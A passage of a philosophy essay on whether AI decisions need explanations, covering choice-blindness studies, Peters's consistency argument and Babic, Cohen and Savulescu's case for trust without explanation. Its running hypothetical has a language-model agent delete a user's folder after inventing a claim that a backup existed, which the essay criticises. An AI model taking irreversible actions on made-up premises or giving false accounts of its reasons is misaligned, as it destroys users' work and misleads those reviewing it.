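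None of this requires a view about what the agent's reasons were. A non-psychologist about the developer's reasons might appeal to Kiener's claim that answering for one's conduct means explaining the good one saw in it, not listing its psychological causes. If the lorry driver told the parents only that a belief and a desire had caused him to turn the wheel, he wouldn't have answered them. A defender of psychologism can reply that the driver answers by stating what he believed and wanted, which is how people normally express these states, so the parents would hear the same answer on either view.

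### Do people and models hold to the reasons they give?

The lorry driver can also assure the family that he takes safety seriously, but the assurance is worth little if it doesn't affect how he drives. According to Peters, people tend to live up to the reasons they give, so even a reason made up after the event can later become a real one.

He draws on experiments about *choice blindness*. Participants chose the more attractive of two faces. The experimenter then handed them the other picture without telling them and asked them to justify their choice. Most didn't notice the switch and gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. Some philosophers have concluded that people are as opaque as neural networks. But when participants later chose between the same two faces again, they kept picking the one they had given reasons for. In another study, researchers gave participants false feedback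 about their views on a policy. This changed their views, and the change was still there a week later, especially among those who had given reasons for the view they didn't originally hold.

Other people help enforce this consistency. If a recruiter says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience and then hires somebody with none, her colleagues are likely to criticise her.

Peters contrasts this with the separate programs that explain an opaque system's output. Suppose such a program reports that a system predicts reoffending from people's age, when it actually uses their ethnicity, which correlates with age. The report has no effect on the system, so the report stays wrong until a programmer corrects it. Peters concludes only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent than those of AI systems.

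His argument doesn't carry over directly to a language-model agent, whose explanation goes back into its own prompt. But any influence the explanation has there normally ends with the conversation, unless a program saves it for later use, whereas the participants in the policy study kept to their reasons for a week. An agent that apologises for deleting a folder and promises to check for backups in future may have no way of remembering that promise.

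Researchers could adapt the choice-blindness experiment to test how much an agent's stated reason influences what it does later in the same conversation. After an agent deletes a folder and says it did so because there was a backup, they could alter the record so that the reason given is that the folder held only temporary files. They could then ask the agent to delete either a folder with a backup or a folder of temporary files. If agents with altered records chose the temporary files more often than agents with unaltered records, the recorded reason would have shaped their later conduct. The result would be equally useful to both sides, since defenders of psychologism would say that the agents had acquired a new belief or desire, and non-psychologists would say that they now acted on a new consideration.

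### Can we trust a system without knowing its reasons?

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu argue that we can. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Trust doesn't require understanding. People have trusted paracetamol for decades because of clinical trials and the institutions that oversee them, although nobody fully understands how it works.
2. Understanding doesn't guarantee trust either. Learning that a transparent system for allocating organs moved owners of red sports cars down the queue would make people trust it less.
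3. A good explanation of a system's decision would supply its motivating reasons, and the available tools for explaining opaque systems can't supply them.
4. A justification needs only normative reasons, which people can provide by reasoning morally about who benefits and who is harmed.
5. So people can trust a system that is reliable and justifiable, even if nobody can explain its decisions.

They compare this to an appeal in an American federal court. The appeal judge usually takes the facts as the trial court found them and asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound. The trial judge's actual motives don't matter, except in extreme cases such as bribery.

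When an agent acts on a false premise, the theory that normative reasons are facts gives the right verdict on the action. If the agent deleted a folder that had no backup, nothing made the deletion safe, even if the agent was convinced that a backup existed. But somebody still has to discover that there was no backup. An appeal judge who accepted "this folder has already been backed up" as a finding of fact would uphold the deletion, so the agent's case needs something more like a trial, in which somebody looks for the backup.

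Finding out which facts to check is easier for some systems than others. A program that ranks patients for kidney transplants works from recorded data, such as age and test results, which a reviewer can check. A language-model agent may rely on a claim that appears only in its reasoning or isn't written down anywhere. The reviewer must then find out what the agent treated as true, which each view counts as at least part of the agent's motivating reason or apparent reason.

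In one of their examples, doctors in a flu outbreak treat the sickest patients first, and refuse treatment to Black patients four times as often as to White patients. The policy may still be justified if the White patients really are sicker, but it may well not be if the doctors' measure fails to detect illness in Black patients. The two cases have the same policy and pattern of refusals, but differ in whether the doctors' premises about who is sick are true.

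The case of the lucky invention is harder for them. The user's brother had copied the folder, so there was a good reason to think nothing would be lost, and the outcome was fine. But nobody should trust an agent that made up the backup. Their reliability requirement helps, because an agent that invents backups will sooner or later delete something irreplaceable, and a large enough trial would show this. They also let a justification depend on the process behind a decision as well as its outcome. But a user can't run a large trial on the only copy of her thesis, and to assess the process she would need to know where the claim about the backup came from.

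*Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* makes the more general objection that people normally rely on explanations to make sure they change the right thing when improving a decision-making process. It also argues that accurate but opaque systems can make the final decision worse when a person has to work with them. Neither point shows that an explanation must be complete. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, argues that explainable AI can provide public justifications for the outputs of opaque systems, and points out that scientists who work without AI also have to live with some uncertainty about their conclusions. This is compatible with his earlier argument, since a reason can justify a decision to the public even if the system doesn't hold itself to that reason afterwards.

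Babic and his co-authors set aside the question of how motivating reasons relate to mental states, but the answer affects how their advice to ignore motivating reasons sounds. If motivating reasons are mental states, the advice seems harmless, because a reviewer can look for the backup without asking about the agent's mind. If they are what the agent treats as true, a reviewer who ignores them doesn't ask which claims to check. On this view, when all goes well, the agent's reason is also the fact that justifies what it does, as Dancy's normative constraint allows. In practice, the reviewer's task is the same on both views, because a defender of psychologism can identify a belief only by saying what the agent believes.
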